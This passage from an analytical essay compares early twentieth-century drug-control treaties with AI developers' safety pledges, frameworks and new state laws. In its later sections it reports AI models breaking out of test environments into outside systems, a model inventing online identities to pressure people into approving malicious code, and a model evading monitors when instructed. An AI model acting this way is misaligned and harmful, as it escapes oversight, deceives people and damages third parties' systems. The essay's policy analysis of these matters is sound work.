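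Several causes of that success took effect within a few years of each other. "Shall control" and the compulsory certificate came into force on the same day in September 1928, the Board started work the following year, and the 1931 limits took effect in 1933. Membership grew throughout, and the United States, which had refused the 1925 treaty, joined the 1931 one. The Depression may also have reduced demand. Later writers credit different measures. Renborg stresses that the League replaced vague phrases such as "best endeavours" with definite obligations, whereas Bayer and Ghodse credit the Central Board with ending large-scale diversion.

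The limits on manufacture cannot explain the fall in German conversion of morphine, which dropped by more than three-quarters between 1929 and 1931, before those limits existed. The drop followed Germany's own controls on esters, which the League had recommended but could not require. Turkey faced exposure but had no obligation to tighten its controls. At Naarden, a certificate for each shipment might have made a difference, but stronger wording in the export article would not have. These episodes suggest that information and outside scrutiny mattered more than how strongly the duties were worded.

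Making certificates compulsory did matter. Governments had been free to adopt them since 1921, and most of the 100 tonnes escaped while the system was still voluntary. After it became compulsory, some manufacturers left western Europe, which suggests the new rules hindered them. But those rules set specific procedures and had a board to follow them up, so they were more than a stronger promise to control the trade.

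According to the argument's fourth step, the control clause failed because of soft wording and missing machinery. The evidence is good for the missing machinery but weaker for the soft wording. Manufacturers could also move to a country outside the agreement, a cause that mattered at least as much and that the argument omits. The 1931 convention dealt with this by setting estimates of drug needs for countries that had never signed it and requiring its members not to supply them with more.

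## What AI developers have promised, and in what words

Most AI pledges use firmer verbs than the control clause. Companies seldom promise only to try, and at Seoul in 2024 sixteen of them promised not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits. The fifth step of the argument, that AI pledges have the same soft wording as the 1912 clause, is therefore wrong about the verbs. The pledges are weak because each company sets its own limits, judges whether its models have crossed them and can rewrite its own policy, whereas no state could rewrite the control clause on its own.

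Most of the promises are in three collective texts and in the companies' own safety frameworks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set at the White House in July 2023 (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). The second text is *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, holds copies of both. The newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

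Anthropic publishes its framework with a log of every revision since 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

### Verbs and what they attach to

| Promise | Verb | What the company owes |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023: testing by insiders and outsiders | "commit to" | A test |
| White House, 2023: a report on each significant new model | "commit to publish" | A document |
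| White House, 2023: protecting unreleased models from theft | "will treat" as core intellectual property | A safeguard |
| White House, 2023: sharing information about risks | "work toward" | Effort |
| Seoul, 2024: a safety framework | "undertake" | A document |
| Seoul, 2024: no model whose risks stay above the threshold | "commit not to" | A halt |
| White House accord, 2026: monitoring, audits and board oversight | "should" | Safeguards and tests |
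| Anthropic, 2026: a report on risks every three to six months | "will publish" | A document |
| Anthropic, 2026: keeping redactions in that report to a minimum | "will aim to" | Effort |
| Anthropic, 2026: waiting for better safeguards when far ahead of rivals | "will delay" | A halt, on conditions |
| Anthropic, 2026: telling the public about a serious breach of the policy | "may" | Nothing |

The 2023 commitments mostly use firm verbs for tests and documents. The companies committed to red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave or help with something harmful, and to bringing in independent experts. They did not promise to act on the results. A company could find that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, publish as much as it thought responsible, release the model anyway, and still have kept its promises to test and to report. The White House's *Ensuring Safe,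 Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) opens by declaring that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before release, but the eight numbered commitments do not include that duty.

The commitments about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that then included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. If "current" meant July 2023, the companies promised to test and report on almost every leading model since. If it refers to the frontier at the time of each release, they promised to do so only for a model more powerful than everything already on the market. On the second reading, a company could match the most dangerous existing model without having to test its own.

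### The Seoul promise to stop

The Seoul signatories accepted a sequence of steps:

1. Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and gives specific examples.
2. It assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold or is getting close.
3. It applies safeguards to keep the risk below the threshold.
4. If no safeguard can do that, it stops.

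The wording of the last step is blunt. The companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company's threshold is a model that could guide a science undergraduate through making a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter, but testers keep finding ways around both. The company must then keep the model off the market and stop developing it. This is a duty of result, so releasing the model would break the promise however hard the company had tried to make it safe. By contrast, none of the three measures in the Hague Convention's control clause obliged a state to close a factory.

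People call both texts soft, but for different reasons. The Hague Convention's control clause was binding in international law but required only effort. The companies that made the Seoul commitments promised a definite result, but no law at the time obliged them to keep that promise.

Each company chooses its own threshold, and a company that sets it high enough may never have to stop. The signatories said they should take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but they did not agree on a minimum threshold. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, said in its press release that companies would not develop or deploy models if the risks "cannot be sufficiently mitigated". It did not mention there that each company decides what is sufficient.

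The signatories also said that the approaches in their eight numbered paragraphs "may evolve", provided they explain the changes in public. The promise to stop is in the fourth paragraph, so read literally, this would let a company replace it with some other way of managing severe risks and publish its reasons. The more natural reading is that the signatories wanted room for better tests and safeguards, since "commit not to" is an odd phrase for something a company can drop at will. They did not appoint anyone to decide which reading is correct.

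### Effort, alternatives and secrets

Anthropic's policy uses the words "best efforts" to describe how the company will find out how safe its rivals are. A closer match to the Convention is Anthropic's statement that it "will strive to advance" a set of industry-wide safety recommendations. The French text of the control clause used the same verb for factories on a state's own soil, whereas Anthropic uses it for what other companies and governments do. Judge Mackie's distinction in the Jet2 case favours Anthropic here, because a promise of effort makes most sense when success depends on outsiders.

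Under the control clause, a government could keep a register of factories instead of licensing them. Some AI pledges offer similar alternatives. In 2023 the companies agreed either to set up prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses in their models or to add AI to their existing reward schemes. Anthropic gives itself a more important choice. When it describes its safeguards in a published Risk Report, it promises either to keep its practices in line with that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It could therefore weaken a safeguard and still keep the promise by reporting the change. Anthropic adds only that it "should make a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

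To protect commercial secrecy, the 1912 conference asked everyone for less detailed statistics. The Seoul companies kept a narrower exception. They may withhold sensitive commercial information only if the harm from revealing it would be out of proportion to the benefit to society, and they should still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. That test is stricter than the 1912 compromise, although each company applies it itself.

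Anthropic may also remove trade secrets from the public version of a Risk Report. It must disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason. Until July 2026 it promised to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show the full report to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive to circulate more widely as the company grows. The 1912 convention required less scrutiny than this for a factory's ledger.

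### Promises that depend on competitors

The procedure in Articles 22 to 24 of the 1912 convention let governments hold back until others had joined. Several AI developers have also made promises that take rivals into account, though in different ways.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allowed it to lower its requirements for a kind of risk if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities of that kind and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release rigorously and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's reason was that a model without safeguards raises the danger whatever other companies do, which limits how much their safeguards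 can achieve.

This argument has some merit. If anyone can get instructions for making a toxin from a rival's model, OpenAI's filter may mostly inconvenience honest chemists. But the requirement to have stronger safeguards than the rival is weak, because it is easy to meet when the rival has none. The main constraint is therefore the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

Google DeepMind and Meta also took competitors into account in their February 2025 frameworks, though less openly. Google DeepMind described its safety measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its most serious risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival had already released a model that made the same attack possible, Meta's model could fall outside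 that level without any change to Meta's framework.

Anthropic went furthest in the other direction at first and then changed course. Under its earlier policy it promised not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. The revision of 24 February 2026 replaced it with promises that depend on what competitors are doing:

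| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed |
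| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish highly capable models, and one rival has strong safeguards while the other has almost none. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. Yet outsiders might most want somebody to stop in a situation like this. The same can happen if Anthropic cannot tell how careful the second rival is. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and will then have to use its best judgement.

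OpenAI's clause of April 2025 required it to keep its full safeguards until it could show that a rival had changed the situation. Its duty therefore remained in place if it did not know what rivals were doing, whereas Anthropic can have no duty to delay when it lacks that knowledge.

"Highly capable" also has a narrow meaning. A model counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also counts if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic defines a dramatic speed-up as at least two years of normal progress in one year. If better chips and better methods each normally contribute a threefold gain a year, normal progress is ninefold a year, and two years of it in one would be 81-fold.

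In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but the overall pace of progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is for runaway acceleration. The change makes sense on those terms, but AI could be doing most of a company's research before the promise to delay takes effect.

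### The case for and against Anthropic's revision

Anthropic describes its reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development as a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". German delegates at The Hague had given a similar reason.

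Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he took significant responsibility for the change and said some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He also acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

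*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it has broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Others asked why any company should make a promise that Anthropic could not. They object partly to the timing, because Anthropic gave up the promise before it faced the situation it feared, a lone pause while careless rivals moved ahead. Anthropic itself wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen".

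The collective action argument is strongest when buyers can go elsewhere, so that one company's restraint changes nothing. AI models are less interchangeable than morphine, so if the most capable developer stops, its rivals may take months to reach the same point, and governments can use the time. Anthropic accepts this in its promise to delay when it is in the lead.

How competitors respond to a company's example also matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible companies attract better recruits, and that rivals copy their practices to keep up. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, an unconditional promise to pause might have led rivals to do the same, and Anthropic has given up some of that influence. But rivals don't have to copy the most expensive practices, and a pause costs far more than publishing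 a report.

A promise that depends on what other companies do can still produce restraint if every company makes one and can see how the rest are acting. Each would then have to match the others' safeguards. But the "strong evidence" that Anthropic requires is hard to get, because a company's safeguards are largely hidden from its rivals. Governments in the 1930s had a similar problem with one another's factories, and partly solved it by sending figures to a central board.

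Anthropic's clause does less damage than the 1912 procedure in one respect. Under that procedure, delay by a few signatories held up the entire convention, including the articles nobody disputed, whereas Anthropic's reports, governance rules and existing protections against chemical and biological misuse apply whatever its rivals do. Anthropic also says that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other situations. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

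The revision is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic and the other signatories promised to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below their thresholds, and they did not make that promise conditional on what their competitors did. Anthropic now says that it "cannot commit" to following its own recommendations unilaterally. Read literally, the commitments allow a signatory's approach to evolve if it gives public reasons, as Anthropic did. On the natural reading, Anthropic has withdrawn part of its promise.

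### Who sets the thresholds and who can rewrite the text

| Text | Who sets the limit | Who judges whether someone has crossed it | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control clause, 1912 | Nobody; it has no limit | Nobody | The states, by a new treaty |
| Drug convention, 1931 | Each government, with questions from four experts | Permanent Central Board | The states, by a new treaty |
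| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company, with outside input "as appropriate" | Each company | Each company can change its approach, with public reasons |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Anthropic | Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer | Its board, after consulting a trust |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. If Anthropic's case for going ahead with a model relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve. Executives therefore cannot rely heavily on this argument on their own authority, but everyone involved is part of the company or its governance.

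A threshold constrains the developer that sets it more if outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it. In August 2025 xAI set itself some numerical limits, including that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries about weapons. Anyone who has the queries can check whether a model meets this limit, though a model could meet it and still be dangerous in ways the queries don't test.

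Anthropic has moved the other way, from specific tests towards broader wording. In 2023 it specified its tests in advance. In 2024 it decided that fixed tests could overlook new dangers, and required a case that a model was safely short of the threshold. Since February 2026 it has mostly asked what would make "a strong argument" for safety, because it found lists of controls too rigid. The benzoylmorphine trade showed the danger of a closed list, but also that broad wording is of little use without somebody to apply it, so Anthropic's wording needs somebody to judge whether its arguments are strong enough.

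At least one outside reviewer must examine an Anthropic Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether it leaves out that much. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but the trust must approve them, and they may not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers see almost everything and may publish their disagreements, so they could report on an AI developer much as an inspector might have reported on a heroin factory, but they cannot stop a release.

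A separate outside review, about once a year, checks only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, so it would catch a missing report but not a poor judgement about risk.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Not all of the changes loosened it. In April the company gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in July it cut the number of staff entitled to see a full report. The board can approve a revision that takes effect on the day of publication.

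Some of Anthropic's most exact wording is in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of aims that it calls public goals and not "hard commitments". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its reward scheme. The goal included writing a report comparing the two. It had a date, a measure and a stated level of confidence ("moderate"), all of which the control clause lacked. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, based on its own comparison.

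In 2023 the companies agreed to outside testing without settling who would audit them or hold them to account, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted. The September 2026 accord partly fills this gap. Its signatories agreed that each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a committee of independent directors to receive the findings. Trump called the accord morally binding and told companies to police themselves, but created no legal duty. He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

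The accord's wording is weaker than Seoul's, because "should" has replaced "commit not to" and none of the four layers is a halt. But an auditor inside the company could learn things that the Seoul signatories could keep private. Amodei had already promised to admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and says they have begun work. He wants a law to require such evaluators at other frontier developers, and describes his own company's measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time".

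## How far AI developers have kept their promises

AI developers have mostly kept the promises that required little of them or helped them sell their products. They have been slower and less consistent with promises that could delay a release. In 2026 OpenAI did hold back its most capable model for several weeks, then released it under safeguards that only OpenAI had to approve. In all these cases the company might have acted the same way without a promise, and there is less evidence about whether promises changed what companies did than about whether companies kept them.

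### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked sixteen companies against the eight commitments of 2023. Seven companies made the commitments first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The researchers turned the commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions. The promise on research into societal risks, for example, became four questions, one about whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

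| Company | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 |
| Anthropic | 80 |
| Google | 77 |
| Microsoft | 73 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67 |
| IBM | 53 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50 |
| Cohere | 43 |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37 |
| Apple | 13 |

The companies' average score was 53 per cent, which slightly overstates how well they kept their promises. They scored highest, at 92 per cent, on the promise to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. But eight of the sixteen make no audio or image models, so they met this promise without doing anything. Leaving it out lowers the average to about 47 per cent.

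Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and none scored more than two out of three. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this promise, 17 and 22.9 per cent. The lower one must be right, because those scores cannot average more than 21 per cent.

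A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, so the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company that described its defences against theft in detail would help thieves. These reasons for not publishing are weaker for the promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, because a reward scheme is of little use if outsiders don't know about it. Eight companies scored zero on that promise too.

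The scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Promises that help sales and promises that cost

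The individual questions are more revealing than the totals.

| What the company promised in 2023 | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 | Nothing; it advertises the product |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 | A membership |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 | Very little |
| Share information with other companies | 9 | Some secrecy |
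| Test for every risk on the White House list | 2 | Specialists and time |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 | Officials see inside |
| Empower its safety teams | 2 | Possibly a later launch |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Money, with little to show customers |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | Little |

Every company described its models' abilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them. All sixteen earned the point for joining a forum by belonging to the same consortium, run by a US government institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving that institute direct access to their models.

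No developer got the point for helping citizens understand AI, even though this costs little, so cost alone does not explain which promises developers kept. Perhaps no customer or official ever asked about it.

The study has no earlier scores and no companies that never signed to compare with, so it cannot measure what the commitments changed. Companies also earned points for some things they had done before making the promise. OpenAI published the results of outside testing of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised such testing at the White House. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, though both had more than fifteen months to act before the researchers' cut-off date. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better. They recommend that companies report, six months after making a promise, what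 they did about it, especially what they changed.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from Paris that week, Wildeford lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Google DeepMind updated its existing framework, and OpenAI reported on its progress.

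The timing helps to separate what the pledge caused from what companies would have done anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, so the Seoul pledge did not cause those. But five companies published their first frameworks at about the same time, just as the deadline arrived, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Germany similarly passed its drug law just before the deadline in the peace treaty. xAI had only a draft by the Seoul deadline and did not finish its framework until August.

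Others missed the deadline altogether. Twenty companies had signed by then, up from sixteen at the summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which appeared nine months after the deadline, found that eight of the twenty had still published nothing, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai.

Publishing a framework does little to determine what a company will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual form as an "if-then commitment", in which a test result triggers a response. At Nvidia, which sorts models into five levels of risk, the response is to require more senior approval. A business unit's leader must approve a model at the fourth level, and an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, must approve one at the fifth.

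Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria, some borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that the wording was often too vague to show whether a company had kept its commitments.

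The newest grading is the summer 2026 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that seven outside experts graded nine companies and that Anthropic led in five of six areas. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole still failed on the gravest risks. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which probably covered the same index, reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

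Anthropic therefore ranked first in the same year that it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. This kind of index compares companies with one another, so a company can weaken a promise and still lead if its rivals promised less to begin with.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. Paying subscribers got it first, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google had promised in 2023 to publish a safety report for each significant new model, but it did not publish one with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It advertised the model as leading on common benchmarks, so the promise applied even on its narrowest reading.

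Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. About three weeks after the release it published a six-page document, which outside researchers criticised for leaving out important details. A fuller version followed at the end of April. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks, some by outside testers.

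The 2023 text set no date for the report, so Google arguably complied with its wording. But once millions of people can use a model, a safety report comes too late to help anyone decide whether to object to the release. The word "experimental" gave Google room to delay the report, much as the right to define "importation" for itself had given Germany room to interpret its obligations in 1912.

Google would probably have published some documentation without the promise, as it had for earlier models, and the promise did not make it delay the release. But the promise gave outsiders something specific to accuse Google of breaking, and Google published the fuller version only after they complained.

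### A disputed line in OpenAI's framework

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "High" for cyber risk, one level below "Critical". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs safeguards against misalignment, where the model acts against the intentions of the people running it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

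*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement.

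The framework's text mostly supports the Midas Project. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the description of the danger, but the list of required safeguards next to it has no such condition. However, the requirement covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, not release to customers, so outsiders could not prove a breach without knowing how the company was using the model internally.

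OpenAI gave its interpretation of the framework in the safety report released with the model, whereas even the German delegates at The Hague put their reading of the export rules in the minutes before anyone signed. The framework does not seem to have changed the release, but it did make OpenAI explain itself. By then a California law also required large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the company faced legal as well as reputational risk.

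### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Six months later OpenAI faced a harder test. Its framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. If a model reached that level, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls to a Critical standard. A group of senior staff recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership decides.

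The trouble began in July 2026, when OpenAI models other than Astra broke out of a test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI was already training Astra at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped some research runs after the Hugging Face break-in |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
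| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion only the night before. It started on the safeguards before it was sure that the threshold applied, as its framework calls for when a model seems likely to cross one.

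The rating also looks cautious. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used web browser and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could have cited that finding to justify a rating below its own threshold.

The measures also had drawbacks for OpenAI and its customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

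It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the letter of its promise, because it never stopped all work on Astra. It paused the parts that fell short of the new controls, and by 18 August some training and testing met them. OpenAI could argue that adopting those controls specified the Critical standard and so ended any duty to halt. It could also argue that Astra was not officially rated Critical until September.

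A critic could answer that OpenAI wrote the standard while it was developing the model that had to meet it. In 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it did not manage to. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices more than three weeks after Astra went on sale.

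OpenAI's evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is substantial but incomplete. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would still have to catch about one attempt in twelve. OpenAI also built a test around the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried in 56 per cent of cases with its normal safeguards off, and Astra never did.

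But OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable in every setting.

OpenAI justified the release by citing these safeguards, not its competitor clause. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had once ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium risk". That rule applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, and it is unclear whether Astra would have met it.

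### Reporting break-ins

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said that its models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the models did not technically escape their test environment. They accidentally had internet access at a stage of testing when they were not supposed to have any.

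In August Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system after a mistake by an outside testing company. The same month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos had invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to a software project. A news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a US congressman, describes both cases.

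The White House and Seoul commitments did not clearly oblige companies to tell the public about break-ins, and Anthropic's own policy says only that the company "may" announce a serious breach of that policy. Anthropic's disclosure therefore went beyond what it had promised, even though it was unflattering. This counts against the idea that softly worded promises must achieve little.

But a company might have other reasons to speak up. An intrusion leaves traces on the victim's computers, so the victim may discover it and go public first. Once OpenAI had confessed, a rival that kept quiet also risked looking worse if its own incidents came out later. Neither pressure applies to an incident that stays inside a company's own network.

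Nobody outside the AI companies can count the incidents the companies have not disclosed. In the drug trade, two governments recorded the same shipments, so Japan's import figures revealed a gap in Britain's export figures. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a second set of records is an outside tester with its own access and the freedom to publish, as the UK institute had with Mythos.

### What the companies would have done anyway

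OpenAI's two-week training pause is weak evidence that its framework worked, because OpenAI says the pause came after the Hugging Face break-in and before it suspected that Astra might be Critical. A company whose models had just hacked another company would probably tighten its security whatever it had promised. However, Axios reported that OpenAI insisted the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

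The US government was also pressing for restraint. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking abilities. Astra's most advanced cyber functions also went to a small group of testers first, but OpenAI might have arranged this without any framework.

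Pressure from staff also matters. Axios quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, who thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. Google's history suggests that such pressure has limits. As Wildeford recounts, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, after its employees protested. It dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition.

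Anthropic, which had also had break-ins, came to the opposite conclusion from OpenAI in August. It said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had no agreed standard to judge them by.

The announcement of 7 August is the part of OpenAI's conduct that is hardest to explain without the framework. Companies do not normally announce, within a day, that an unreleased product might be too dangerous to sell, and OpenAI could have tightened its security quietly instead. In the framework, first published in December 2023, OpenAI had already named the danger and set out how it would respond. It cited the framework as its reason for slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

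Outsiders can also quote a published promise, as the parliamentarians did with Google's and the Midas Project did with OpenAI's. Sir William Collins had used the 1912 convention in the same way in Parliament.

The Astra delay lasted 27 days from the first public warning to the release. OpenAI has not yet had to withhold a finished model for a year while a rival sold an equally capable one.

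## Laws that now stand behind AI safety promises

The White House and Seoul promises had no enforcement machinery when the companies made them, and the fifth step of the argument treats AI pledges that way. But since 1 January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can owe California up to $1 million. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union can impose much larger fines. The main weakness of the three American laws is that companies write the frameworks they must follow and can change them.

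### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the act. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have five main duties:

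- They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework.
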